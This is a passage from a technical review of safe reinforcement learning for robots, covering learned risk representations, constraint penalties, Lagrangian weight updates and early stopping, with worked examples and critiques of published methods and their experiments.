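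SVL's likelihood allows only two kinds of record, runs that reach the goal and runs that stop before it, so a fall that ends the run needs careful handling. If the learner counts a fall at step 10 as the second kind, it assumes that only the recording stopped there and estimates the rest from runs in which the robot stayed upright. An action that usually ends in a fall could then look like a quick way to the goal, much as it does after rescaling in contrastive learning. A designer can avoid this by recording the fallen robot as never reaching the goal, however many steps pass.

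## Learned representations of danger

To estimate risk, the predictors described so far use a network that first turns the observation into a representation, a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers. The network's last layers then compute the risk from that vector. The representation is usually a by-product of learning to estimate risk, but researchers can also train it directly, so that equally dangerous states have similar vectors and even a linear function of the vector gives a good estimate. The policy can then take the vector as an input too.

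Learned representations help because violations are rare. Suppose a robot with a camera records 1,000 runs of 500 steps and falls off a ledge 20 times. A network that learns risk straight from the images must learn what an edge looks like, how far away it is and why speed matters from only those 20 falls. If the representation already contained the distance d to the ledge and the speed v, the robot could no longer avoid falling when v²/2a > d, and only the braking deceleration a would be unknown. Twenty falls may be enough to estimate that one number. The other 499,980 steps contain no violation, but they show how the robot moves, so the representation can be trained on all of them, for example by predicting the next state.

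The representation must keep all the information that the risk depends on. If it leaves out speed, for example, no last layer can recover that information. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) notes that in a constrained problem one representation must support both the reward and the constraint, so errors in the representation affect both.

### Features that predict feasibility

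*Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents FCSRL, a method designed for tasks where the cost is binary and mostly 0. FCSRL uses two losses to train an encoder, a network that turns a state s into a representation z.

The first loss concerns motion. A second network takes z and the action, predicts the next state's representation, and repeats this for four steps. The loss is small when the predicted and actual vectors point in the same direction. The encoder could achieve this by giving every state the same vector, so the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, much like a safety critic's target network. The loss uses similar pairs (the predicted and actual next states) but no dissimilar ones, so it isn't contrastive.

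The second loss makes z predict a feasibility score, the largest discounted cost still to come:

F(s, a) = E[max over t of γ^t c_t]

FCSRL trains its feasibility score F toward the target max{c, γF(s′)}. When the cost is binary, this target equals c + (1 − c)γF(s′), which is the safety critic's recursion, so the feasibility score is a discounted risk. FCSRL uses the score to shape the features rather than to judge actions, as a safety critic would.

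The learner already needs to predict the discounted sum of costs to enforce its constraint, but this sum is a harder target than the feasibility score because a slightly different route can change it a great deal. In these tasks, a robot that enters a hazard zone continues its episode and incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside. At γ = 0.99, the sum on entry is 1 for a robot that clips the corner of a zone for one step and 18.2 for one that crosses for 20 steps. The feasibility score is 1 for both. Cen and colleagues prove that, along any recorded run, the score changes no more from step to step on average than the sum does. The score would lose this advantage if the first violation ended the episode, because the two would then be identical.

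On tasks with numerical sensor readings, the policy and its critics receive both the raw state and z. On camera tasks they receive only z. The tests used six tasks of the first kind and three of the second from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots that move among hazards. The main learning algorithm was Lagrangian, which means that it subtracts costs from the reward with a weight that rises while costs exceed a limit. This keeps costs close to the limit of 10 whatever the features, so better features show up mainly as higher reward:

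| Version | Reward, PointGoal2 | Cost, PointGoal2 | Reward, PointButton1 | Cost, PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FCSRL | 12.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| Without the motion loss | 10.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Without the feasibility loss | 7.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Representation only, no raw state | 5.9 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

The feasibility loss matters more than the motion loss, although on PointButton1 its effect is within the variation between seeds. Removing the raw state hurts performance most. Cen and colleagues suggest that the learned vector drops information about the task, such as the distance to the goal. *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* instead uses one representation for the reward and another for the cost.

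Cen and colleagues also tested directly whether danger is easy to read from the vectors. They recorded 50 runs on PointGoal2 and fitted linear models to the vectors. The models predicted feasibility with a squared error of 0.139 from vectors trained on feasibility and 0.217 from vectors trained on the cost sum. When they predicted the cost sum, the errors were nearly equal, at 17.6 and 17.3 respectively. This evidence is modest because the difference in feasibility error is smaller than the spread between seeds for the vectors trained on the cost sum.

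On two tasks with cost limits from 5 to 40, FCSRL's lead was largest at the strictest limits. Above 30, FCSRL performed about as well as features trained on the cost sum and SALE, which learns features from motion alone. This makes sense because a policy that ignores safety already meets the constraint at loose limits.

### The number of steps to danger

Mistakes early in training can make an agent too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) demonstrates this on a small grid island, where the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. Entering the water brings a penalty and ends the episode. An ordinary deep Q-network, which received only an image of the grid, soon gave low values to every cell and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the input also included the agent's distance from the nearest water,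 the network gave low values only to cells near the water, kept exploring and learned to reach the goal.

That distance is usually unavailable, so Mani and colleagues train a steps-to-cost model to estimate a similar quantity, the number of steps until a violation. After each episode, they label each state with the number of steps that remained before the violation. If there was no violation, every state gets the largest label, the safety horizon, which means "safe within the range the model covers". The network outputs a probability for each bin of step counts and is trained with an ordinary classification loss, without contrastive pairs. The policy receives these probabilities along with its usual input. The method adds no filter or penalty, so the policy learns how to use the probabilities from the task's own rewards and costs.

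The steps-to-cost model's list of probabilities distinguishes two cases that a safety critic with a risk discount of 0.8 scores the same, at 0.33. If a fall is certain in five steps, the model would put all its weight on "5". If there is a 41% chance of a fall at the next step, it would put 0.41 on "1". A robot that needs three steps to brake can still prevent the fall in the first case, but in the second it cannot brake in time, so whether it falls depends on chance.

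Mani and colleagues added the model to four existing safe learning methods on four tasks. Both safety and performance improved in all sixteen comparisons, though sometimes by less than the spread between seeds. With constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a simulated hand dropped its pen 4,797 times during training instead of 6,667, and a driving agent's success rate rose from 9% to 47%. In PointGoal1, a navigation task, the gain was mostly in performance, with the average return rising from 6.25 to 11.63 and the cost per hundred steps falling from 1.61 to 1.49.

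They also argue that the model becomes more important as observations become more complex, based on tests with three sensors:

| Sensor | Return, CPO alone | Return, with steps-to-cost | Cost per 100 steps, CPO alone | Cost per 100 steps, with steps-to-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Depth camera | 3.78 | 9.44 | 1.91 | 1.66 |
| Colour camera | 2.54 | 8.13 | 2.00 | 1.70 |

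The gain in return grows from about 80% with lidar to 220% with a colour camera. But the absolute gain is between 5.2 and 5.7 with every sensor, so the percentages rise mainly because plain CPO does worse with cameras. The reductions in cost, of 7%, 13% and 15%, support the argument a little better. The paper lists these reductions as 20%, 27% and 30%, but those figures do not follow from its own rates.

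The ablation compared three kinds of safety information. A single estimate of risk under the current policy did not help, which Mani and colleagues attribute to CPO already having a cost critic. A distribution over steps helped when it was learned from the current policy's runs, and helped most when it was learned from the runs of many past policies.

This last result may seem to conflict with the warning from Srinivasan and colleagues that data from reckless policies makes cautious actions look dangerous. The difference is probably in how the agent uses the risk estimate. A filter that overestimates risk blocks safe actions, but a policy that receives the same inflated estimate as an input can learn to discount it. Old data also covers more states. But data can be too old, and for methods that learn only from fresh runs, Mani and colleagues discard data from the oldest policies.

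A model trained on one task can help with another. In one experiment, a model trained on PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons in order, was transferred to PointGoal1. CPO learned faster with the frozen model than without it, but a model trained from scratch on PointGoal1 gave better final results. With further training, the transferred model matched those results and met the constraint sooner.

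The model's main weakness is its limited horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The first state on the track is already irrecoverable, but the violation is so many steps away that the model rates that state as safe.

### Distance from past failures

A representation can also serve as a map of past accidents. If dangerous situations lie close together in it, a new one that lands among them is probably dangerous too. ADVICE (adaptive shielding with a contrastive autoencoder) uses such a map to decide whether to block an action. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, train the map with this contrastive loss for two state-action pairs with vectors z₁ and z₂:

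- ‖z₁ − z₂‖² if both pairs are safe or both are unsafe
- max(0, m − ‖z₁ − z₂‖²) if one is safe and the other unsafe

The first line pulls pairs of the same kind together, and the second pushes pairs of different kinds apart until their squared distance reaches the margin m. A decoder also reconstructs the original input from the two-number vector, and its error is added as a further loss.

The labels come from 1,000 episodes in which the agent learns without protection. A state-action pair is labeled unsafe if the next state is a crash, and safe if it comes first in its episode or if the next state completes the task. All other pairs are "inconclusive" and are left out of training. With up to 1,000 steps per episode, there could be a million pairs. If each episode had at most one crash or success, only about 2,000 of them would be labeled safe or unsafe.

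After that the filter checks every action. It finds the five labelled pairs nearest to the proposed one on the map and allows the action if at least K of them are safe, where K starts at 4. Otherwise it tries a grid of alternative actions and picks the one with the highest expected return among those that pass. If none passes, the agent takes the original action. SQRL and the conservative safety critic would instead choose the least risky candidate, but ADVICE measures risk only by counting neighbours.

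K varies between 3 and 5 depending on recent crash rates. It rises by one if the crash rate over the last three episodes exceeds the rate over the last 25, μ, by more than one standard deviation, √(μ(1 − μ)), and falls by one if the three-episode rate is lower by as much. When μ is between 0 and one half, the standard deviation is larger than μ, so the three-episode rate would have to be negative for K to fall. The filter therefore rarely relaxes unless the agent has gone 25 episodes without a crash.

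In simulated driving among obstacles, ADVICE had about 50% fewer violations than the earlier methods, which included a Lagrangian method and the conservative safety critic. The main comparison excludes violations from the 1,000 unprotected episodes at the start. Bethell and colleagues report that ADVICE still ends up with fewer violations than the Lagrangian method, which applies its penalty from the first episode. The ADVICE agent took longer routes around obstacles and earned less reward, but doubling the time limit closed most of that gap. Training took 12 to 24 hours per run, compared with 3 to 5 hours for the other methods.

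There is no test of ADVICE without its contrastive loss. The closest comparison is with a "tabular shield", which stores the raw readings and action before each crash and blocks close matches. It never blocked anything, because no later situation matched a stored one across some 32 readings plus the action. This shows that the raw input needs some compression, but a plain autoencoder might have provided it. In the other tests, which varied the settings, a higher K led to fewer crashes and fewer goals reached, and a longer unprotected phase made the filter better but led to more crashes before the filter started.

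A theorem bounds the chance that ADVICE misclassifies a new pair by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the smallest distance on the map between any safe and any unsafe pair, and σ is the size of the noise, which the proof assumes to be Gaussian. If even one safe pair and one unsafe pair share a point on the map, D is 0 and the bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, use almost the same loss to solve the opposite problem, false alarms. They start from a filter by Karimpanal and colleagues, which combines action values learned on several related tasks and flags as unsafe any action whose value is below the average for the current state. The filter therefore flags at least one action in every state, even in the middle of an empty room, unless all the values are equal. If the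 values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it flags the third action although that action is safe. When the only reward is at the goal, an agent that can rarely take the flagged actions may never find the goal.

The method checks the state before it checks the action. A state counts as unsafe if it is a violation or if some available action could cause one at the next step. The contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of states with the same label and pushes apart those of safe and unsafe states. While it learns the task, the agent stores the vectors of up to 100 unsafe states it has visited and measures the average distance from its current state to ten of them. If that average is below 2.5, the old action filter runs. Otherwise the agent takes its own action. The loss applies its margin of 10 to squared distances, so it penalizes safe and unsafe states that are closer than √10, or about 3.2, which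 is slightly above the 2.5 threshold.

The average distance works only if all the unsafe states form a single cluster. If they formed two equally sized clusters 6 apart, a state in the middle of one would be about 3 from the unsafe states on average, and would count as safe. ADVICE avoids this problem because it uses only the nearest neighbours.

The experiments used three grid mazes with rivers of lava, where the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Doan and colleagues report that their agent learned more efficiently than the one with the original filter and balanced exploration and safety better. The two agents differ only in the state check, so this comparison is also the ablation. Because the check can only cancel the filter's warnings, it can't catch dangerous actions that the filter misses, and each time it wrongly classifies a state as safe, it cancels a warning that may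 have been correct.

### Good and bad demonstrations

Demonstrations are another source of failures. They are often used to learn skills. A network turns an abstract action, a vector drawn from a normal distribution, into a real movement that resembles the demonstrations. The policy for a new task then chooses among abstract actions. Even random choices produce sensible movements, so the policy learns quickly.

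*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) found that training such a network only on safe and successful demonstrations is risky. The training data then contains no unsafe actions, and networks of this type can assign high probability to data unlike what they were trained on. On held-out data from a grasping task, PARROT, an earlier skill-learning method, assigned high probability to many unsafe actions.

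SAFER trains on unsafe demonstrations as well. It also infers a safety variable c, a vector that describes what is dangerous in the present situation, from a window of recent states. In a household, for example, c could encode where people and animals are. For a safe action a and an unsafe action a⁻, training maximises the average of

log p(a | s, c) − λ log p(a⁻ | s, c)

minus a term that keeps c close to a standard distribution. The contrast here is between actions. The loss makes demonstrated safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely, and c has to carry whatever information helps with that. The second part of the formula has no upper limit, so training can reward memorising the unsafe examples, as the positive-unlabelled loss does without its floor.

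The safety variable c affects the policy through the skills. The policy picks an abstract action, and the network uses the state and c to turn it into a movement. On a new task the policy is rewarded only for success and gets no signal about violations, so all its information about safety has to come from the old demonstrations. Because the network is invertible, the policy can still produce any movement, including an unsafe one, by picking the corresponding abstract action. Training makes unsafe movements improbable by assigning them to abstract actions far from the centre of the normal distribution. The algorithm also takes a "safety bound", presumably to keep the policy away from those extremes.

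Slack and colleagues report that their method has a higher success rate and fewer safety violations than leading skill-learning methods on grasping tasks modelled on the board game Operation.

SAFER needs a person or a simulator to label each step of the demonstrations as safe or unsafe. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) doesn't use cost or reward labels for individual steps. It uses a small set of runs that someone has marked as non-preferred, such as recordings of drivers who ran red lights, and a large "union" set of runs that completed the task with varying amounts of unsafe behaviour. The union set resembles the unlabelled data in positive-unlabelled learning because it may also contain bad runs.

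Their encoder turns each state-action pair into a vector, from which a linear function computes a cost between 0 and 1. Two losses train this cost model together. The contrastive loss treats steps from the same short stretch of a run as similar and steps from different stretches as dissimilar, whether or not either is safe. The preference loss supplies the information about danger. It adds up the discounted costs C of a non-preferred stretch N and a union stretch U, and raises the probability

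exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U))

If the totals are 3 and 1, this comes to 0.88. Some union runs are as bad as the non-preferred ones, so the loss sometimes trains the model in the wrong direction. Burnwal and colleagues argue that this does little harm because union runs are safer on average.

If two compared stretches have the same length, adding 0.2 to the cost of every step raises both totals equally and leaves the preference loss unchanged. The learned cost therefore cannot be read as a probability of failure, and a limit on the total has no fixed meaning, so a designer has to tune the limit.

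The representation influences the policy only through this cost. A critic learns the long-term cost by bootstrapping, and the policy imitates the union runs as closely as it can while keeping the predicted cost below a limit. In tests on navigation tasks and tasks with a speed limit, Burnwal and colleagues report that their policy was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best earlier method's and still performed the task well.

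### Same view, different speed

Two robots that look the same in a single camera frame are a hard test for all these designs. Both are 2 m from the ledge, but one is moving at 3 m/s and will fall because it needs 2.25 m to stop, while the other is moving at 1 m/s and can stop easily.

If the encoder receives only that frame, it will give both robots the same vector, whatever the training signal. To distinguish them, it needs a speed reading or at least two frames. At ten frames per second, the fast robot was about 2.3 m from the edge one frame ago and the slow one about 2.1 m. SAFER's window of recent states contains this information. As Bethell and colleagues describe it, ADVICE observes only lidar distances, so it would give both robots the same vector whenever they propose the same action. CURL, a contrastive method that treats two altered copies of one image as similar, earned almost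 no reward and incurred almost no safety cost on a driving task. Cen and colleagues attribute this to its focus on single images and its neglect of how states change over time.

Suppose now that the input does include the speed. The training signals still differ in whether they make the encoder use it. The table assumes that both robots brake fully and that the controller acts every 0.1 seconds:

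| Training signal | Fast robot | Slow robot | Effect on the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the input | Almost the same input | Almost the same input | Little pressure to separate |
| Predict the next state | 1.7 m from the edge | 1.9 m from the edge | Separates |
| Feasibility score, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | Separates |
| Steps to violation, horizon of 20 | 10 steps | Safe | Separates |
| Steps to violation, horizon of 5 | Safe | Safe | Merges |
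| ADVICE's labels | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | None |
| Doan and colleagues' labels | Safe | Safe | Merges |

Predicting the next state gives fast and slow robots different representations without any recorded falls, so it suits tasks where violations are rare. But it separates them just as strongly in the middle of a room, where the difference is harmless. The feasibility score and the steps-to-cost labels separate the robots because one is in danger, but these signals need recorded falls to do so. This is a reason to combine the two kinds of signal, as FCSRL does.

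The labels of Doan and colleagues do harm here. Neither robot can go over the edge within one step, so both count as safe, and the contrastive loss pulls their vectors together. The same rule works well in the lava mazes, because the agent comes to rest after every move and can always turn away from the lava, but it fails for robots with momentum. ADVICE's labels do less harm because the loss leaves out both robots, but their vectors then depend on how the network happens to generalise from the last moments before a crash.

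For SAFER, the outcome depends on which actions are labeled unsafe. If only the final step over the edge is labeled unsafe, both robots' braking at 2 m counts as safe, and the loss raises the probability of both actions. If a person also labels the decision to drive at 3 m/s so close to the edge as unsafe, training favors a safety variable that encodes speed.

OSIL's contrastive loss pushes apart any steps from different stretches, so it separates the two robots if they come from different runs. However, it also pulls together neighbouring steps of the same run. The fast robot could still have stopped at 2.3 m from the edge, but not one step later at 2 m. The loss draws these two states together, which blurs the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states that a risk predictor has to find. The preference loss can restore the distinction if fast approaches are more common in the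 non-preferred runs. This is likely in the tasks with a speed limit, because speed makes those runs unsafe.

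## Using predicted risk to penalise rewards and stop episodes

An accurate risk estimate helps only if it changes what the agent does. The simplest way to use it is to keep the learning algorithm the same and subtract a penalty from the reward at every step, with a larger penalty when the predicted risk is higher. The agent then learns to avoid danger the same way it learns the rest of its task. Some methods also end the episode when the predicted risk gets too high.

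### From a constraint to a penalty

The penalised reward is

r̂ = r − λ · p

where p is the predicted risk of the action and λ, which is never negative, is the penalty weight. It comes from the constrained problem of maximising the expected return J_r with the expected cost J_c limited to d. Lagrangian relaxation replaces that limit with a price:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over policies of [J_r − λ(J_c − d)]

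For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The outer problem sets λ, which must increase as long as the inner problem's best policy exceeds the limit d.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that earns 10 and ends in a fall one time in five, take a detour that earns 8 and ends in a fall one time in a hundred, or stay where it is and earn nothing. With a penalty of λ per fall, the three options are worth 10 − 0.2λ, 8 − 0.01λ and 0 on average. The robot takes the shortcut if λ is below about 10.5, takes the detour if λ is between 10.5 and 800, and stays where it is if λ is above 800. A poorly chosen λ therefore makes the robot either reckless or inactive. The acceptable range is wide here, but a designer who doesn't know the risks can't calculate its limits, and multiplying all rewards by 100 also multiplies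 both limits by 100.

### Learning the weight

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, let the algorithm find λ. After measuring the cost of recent runs, their method (RCPO) applies the update

λ ← max{0, λ + α(J_c − d)}

where α is a small step size. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) still describes RCPO as a representative safe learning algorithm and uses the same update.

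With a limit of 0.05, the robot above starts on the shortcut, whose cost of 0.2 raises λ until it passes 10.5. The robot then switches to the detour, its cost drops to 0.01, and λ slowly falls until the robot returns to the shortcut. To limit such swings, Tessler and colleagues update the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. They prove that the method converges to a policy that meets the constraint, provided training can't get stuck at a policy that breaks it.

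Their robot experiments limited the average motor torque to 25% and compared RCPO with fixed weights. The cost was torque, not falls, but the results show how hard it is to choose a weight by hand:

| Weight | Swimmer: torque | Swimmer: reward | HalfCheetah: torque | HalfCheetah: reward | Ant: torque | Ant: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4% | 94.4 | 37.8% | 2,989.5 | 36.7% | 1,313.1 |
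| 0.1 | 32.8% | 16.5 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 16.6% | 1,012.2 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 | 13.9% | −2.4 | 16.7% | 957.2 |
| RCPO | 24.0% | 72.7 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 15.2% | 1,031.5 |

A weight of 0.1 worked well for the Ant, left the Swimmer over the limit and reduced the HalfCheetah's reward to about zero. RCPO did better overall, although it left the HalfCheetah slightly over the limit and did badly on a fourth robot, Walker2d. Walker2d met the limit and earned a reward of 3,364 without any penalty, but under RCPO it earned 592 and ended just above the limit.

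### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Some changes to the reward make no difference to which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the potential of every intermediate state enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may alter the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the task.

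Designers use such potential-based shaping to speed up learning. If a robot earns a point for each metre towards its charging dock and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect points forever by driving in circles. With a potential, it would lose those points again as it moved away from the dock.

Unlike potential-based shaping, a risk penalty is meant to change the optimal policy. Suppose the shaping potential Φ is −10 times the predicted risk, and γ is 1 for simplicity. A robot that passes close to the ledge, with risks of 0, 0.5 and 0, loses 5 and then gets 5 back. A robot whose risk goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 before it falls loses 5 twice, but it gets all 10 back when it falls, because the potential must be 0 after the episode ends for shaping to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Shaping of this kind can help a robot learn faster, but it can't make a safe route optimal if the original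 reward favours a dangerous one. With λ = 10, the penalised reward r − λp subtracts 5 for the near miss and 15 for the approach to the fall, and the robot gets neither amount back.

### Risk Preventive Training

Zhang and Guo combine the penalty with a stopping rule in a method they call Risk Preventive Training. The risk estimate comes from their contrastive classifier, and each step of training goes as follows:

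1. The policy chooses an action and the robot carries it out.
2. If the robot enters an unsafe state, the algorithm adds the state-action pair to its store of risky pairs, raises λ if the bound described below requires it, and ends the episode.
3. Otherwise the policy chooses the next action, and the classifier predicts the risk of both the action just taken and the next one.
4. The algorithm subtracts λ times the first prediction from the reward and stores the transition.
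5. If the second prediction exceeds the risk threshold η, the algorithm ends the episode before the robot takes that action.

The algorithm then updates the classifier with risky pairs and past transitions, and updates the policy with the penalised rewards.

Two details weaken the penalty. First, the algorithm stores each reward with the penalty already subtracted, so a transition recorded while the classifier was still untrained keeps its outdated penalty every time the policy learns from it. Computing the penalty when the learner samples the transition would avoid this. Second, a violation ends the loop before step 4, so the policy never trains on the action that caused the fall and can only estimate its value from similar actions.

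A more basic problem is that the method replaces the binary cost with the predicted risk at every step, so the agent pays for the same fall many times. If the predictions are accurate for the current policy, a fall after T steps adds on average

λ(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

in discounted penalties. At γ = 0.99 this is 9.6λ for a fall after 10 steps and 63.4λ for a fall after 100. A later fall therefore costs more than an earlier one, whereas under the binary cost it would cost less. The penalty still favours policies that avoid falling altogether. But early in training, when the robot falls whatever it does, the penalty can teach it to fall sooner.

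### How large must the weight be?

Zhang and Guo set the cost threshold to 0. Predicted risks are almost never exactly 0, so no policy meets this threshold and the outer minimisation would raise λ forever. Zhang and Guo instead derive a finite minimum for λ by comparing a run that ends in a violation after H steps with a safe run of the same length.

The failing run should have the lower total even in the least favourable case, in which it earns the highest possible reward, r_max, at every step and the safe run earns the lowest, r_min. The proof assumes that the safe run pays no penalty. For the failing run, it assumes that risk rises in a straight line from p₀ at the first step to 1 at the violation. The risk then crosses the threshold η after

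T = H · (η − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

steps, rounded down. The proof counts no penalty before that point and a penalty of λη at every later step. Both figures are lower than the true ones, so this simplification doesn't weaken the argument. The penalties outweigh the difference in reward if

λ > (1 − γ^H)(r_max − r_min) / [η γ^T (1 − γ^(H−T))]

With γ = 0.99, H = 100, p₀ = 0 and a reward range of 1, the discounted difference in reward over 100 steps is at most 63.4. If η = 0.9, only the last ten steps carry a penalty. These penalties total 3.48λ, so λ must exceed 18.2. If η = 0.5, the penalties over the last fifty steps total 11.95λ, so λ must exceed only 5.3.

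The straight line is a strong assumption. For a robot that brakes well at the ledge, the risk jumps from 0 to 1 at the 2.25 m mark. On a floor where every step has the same small chance of a slip, the risk stays almost flat until the robot slips.

The bound also grows very quickly when the robot falls late:

| Steps before the violation | Minimum λ at η = 0.5 | Minimum λ at η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
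| 100 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| 500 | 27 | 257 |
| 1,000 | 306 | about 14,900 |

The algorithm raises λ whenever the length of a failing run raises the bound, and never lowers it. If a robot learns to walk well and then falls once after 1,000 steps, the formula requires a weight of nearly 14,900 at η = 0.9. A predicted risk of 0.01% would then bring a penalty larger than the most reward the robot can earn in a step. The weight is so large because the proof discounts everything from the start of the run, which leaves late penalties with almost no effect. But the decision that matters comes just before the danger, when the penalties are close and discounted much less.

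### What early stopping does to the bound

The proof adds up penalties from step T onwards, when the risk is above η. But the algorithm stops the episode as soon as the next action's risk exceeds η, so those steps never happen. The proof assigns a penalty of 0 to the steps that remain, so it doesn't apply to the algorithm as printed.

The conclusion can still hold if risk rises in a straight line, because the earlier steps have penalties that were left out of the proof. In the example with η = 0.9, the discounted risks over the first 90 steps add up to 22.5. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robot can earn at most 59.5 in that time, so any λ above about 2.6 makes the stopped run worse than a safe run that earns nothing, and a λ of 18.2 is more than enough. If the risk jumps from 0 to 1, every stored step has a penalty of 0 and λ has no effect. The robot then loses only the rewards it would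 have earned later, which discourages it from triggering a stop if those rewards are positive but encourages it to do so if they are negative.

The penalties can make rewards negative. The proof applies no penalty to safe runs, but the algorithm penalises every step. At λ = 18.2, a robot that earns the maximum reward of 1 at a predicted risk of 0.1 receives 1 − 1.82 = −0.82 per step, or a discounted total of −82 if it continues indefinitely. Three steps at risks of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85 would add penalties of only about 32. If the critic assigns a value of 0 to everything after a stop, the robot does better by raising its risk until the rule stops it. If the critic doesn't treat the stop as the end of the episode, it has to estimate the value of a state from which it has no data. The printed algorithm doesn't specify how the critic treats stopped episodes.

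Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. They train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, using an algorithm that turns constraint violations into random terminations and scales down the reward accordingly. If the reward includes a penalty for a related quantity, the scaling shrinks that penalty just when a violation occurs. They therefore replace such penalties with bounded, non-negative bonuses, so the scaling can only reduce the reward. For predicted risk p, this would mean adding λ(1 − p) to the reward at each step instead of subtracting λp. Another solution is to add a large penalty for the termination itself.

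### Predicting the fall with a model

Thomas and colleagues take this second route in Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), the main rival in Zhang and Guo's experiments. In the theory, a robot that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step, which is worth −C/(1 − γ) in total. If every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H* steps, then

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

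makes every safe action better than every unsafe one.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, C must exceed 0.106, so the penalty for ending the episode must be at least 10.6. An unsafe action can then earn at most 9.56 over ten steps, and the discounted penalty at the violation takes away the same amount. The required penalty doesn't depend on the length of the run before the dangerous decision, so it doesn't grow without limit as the robot learns to walk further.

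SMBPO identifies dangerous actions by predicting their consequences. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state, then runs the current policy in these models for ten steps from recorded states, choosing a network at random for each prediction. If the policy reaches a predicted state that the engineer has labelled unsafe, SMBPO trains the critic with a penalty, C, for ending there. The algorithm recalculates C as it observes new rewards. About 90% of each training batch comes from simulated steps.

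The safety proof requires that the predictions always include the true next state and that each action is evaluated by its worst prediction. In practice, Thomas and colleagues average over the models, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore well. Their appendix sketches an extension from deterministic to random outcomes, but for rewards between 0 and 1 no positive C can satisfy its conditions. To see why, suppose one action has a 10% chance of an immediate fall and another has a 10.5% chance of a fall ten steps later. If the penalty for a fall is K, discounting makes the expected penalties 0.1K and 0.095K, so the riskier action has the smaller expected penalty however large K is.

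On four simulated robots, with five runs each, SMBPO had a fraction of the violations of model-free methods, including Recovery RL and SQRL, and earned similar or better rewards. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward wouldn't already encode safety. When they tested fixed values of C, higher values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. SMBPO also needs a lot of computation, up to 72 hours per run on one graphics processor.

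### How Risk Preventive Training compared

Zhang and Guo used the same four robots, Ant, Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They built their method on soft actor-critic and set the stopping threshold to 0.9. They compared it with SMBPO, RCPO and a version of Lagrangian relaxation that limits the risk estimated by a safety critic and adjusts λ during training. Each method ran three times per robot for a million steps.

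Plots of reward against total violations show that Risk Preventive Training and SMBPO earned much more reward than the other two methods, even after those methods had committed many violations. Risk Preventive Training did better than SMBPO on Hopper and Humanoid, and slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah. Zhang and Guo explain that their method needed more examples of unsafe states at the start on Ant and Cheetah. Matching SMBPO would be a good result for Risk Preventive Training, because it doesn't have to learn a model of the robot's motion.

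However, the way violations are counted favours their method. When the rule stops an episode, the simulator resets the robot and records no violation. If the predictions are accurate, at least 90% of the runs stopped at a threshold of 0.9 would have ended in a violation under the same policy. The comparison methods have no such rule, so all their falls count. A real robot already losing its balance would keep falling after the episode ended. Zhang and Guo don't report how many episodes the rule stopped, and they didn't test the penalty and the rule separately, so it isn't clear how much either contributes.

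The weaker baselines may also have done worse because their risk discounts were too low. Thomas and colleagues ran RCPO and Lagrangian relaxation on the same robots with discounts of 0.5 or 0.6, using the code base that Zhang and Guo later adapted. At 0.6, a fall certain to happen in five steps has a risk of only 0.08. If Zhang and Guo kept similar settings, part of the gap comes from critics that heavily discounted future falls rather than from the contrastive classifier.

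Their later results also cast doubt on the ranking. In 2022 they reported that SMBPO earned high rewards on all four robots and was ahead of their own method on Ant. In their 2026 paper on skills, Zhang and Guo ran SMBPO five times on the same robots for the same number of steps, and it failed to learn a good policy on Ant. It still had the highest reward per violation there, 28.7 against 23.5 for their new method. Dividing reward by violations can overrate an agent that achieves little and therefore seldom falls, and one of the two main comparisons in the 2022 paper uses a similar ratio. The 2026 paper doesn't include Risk Preventive Training, so it doesn't show which of the older methods is better.

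### What a penalty cannot do

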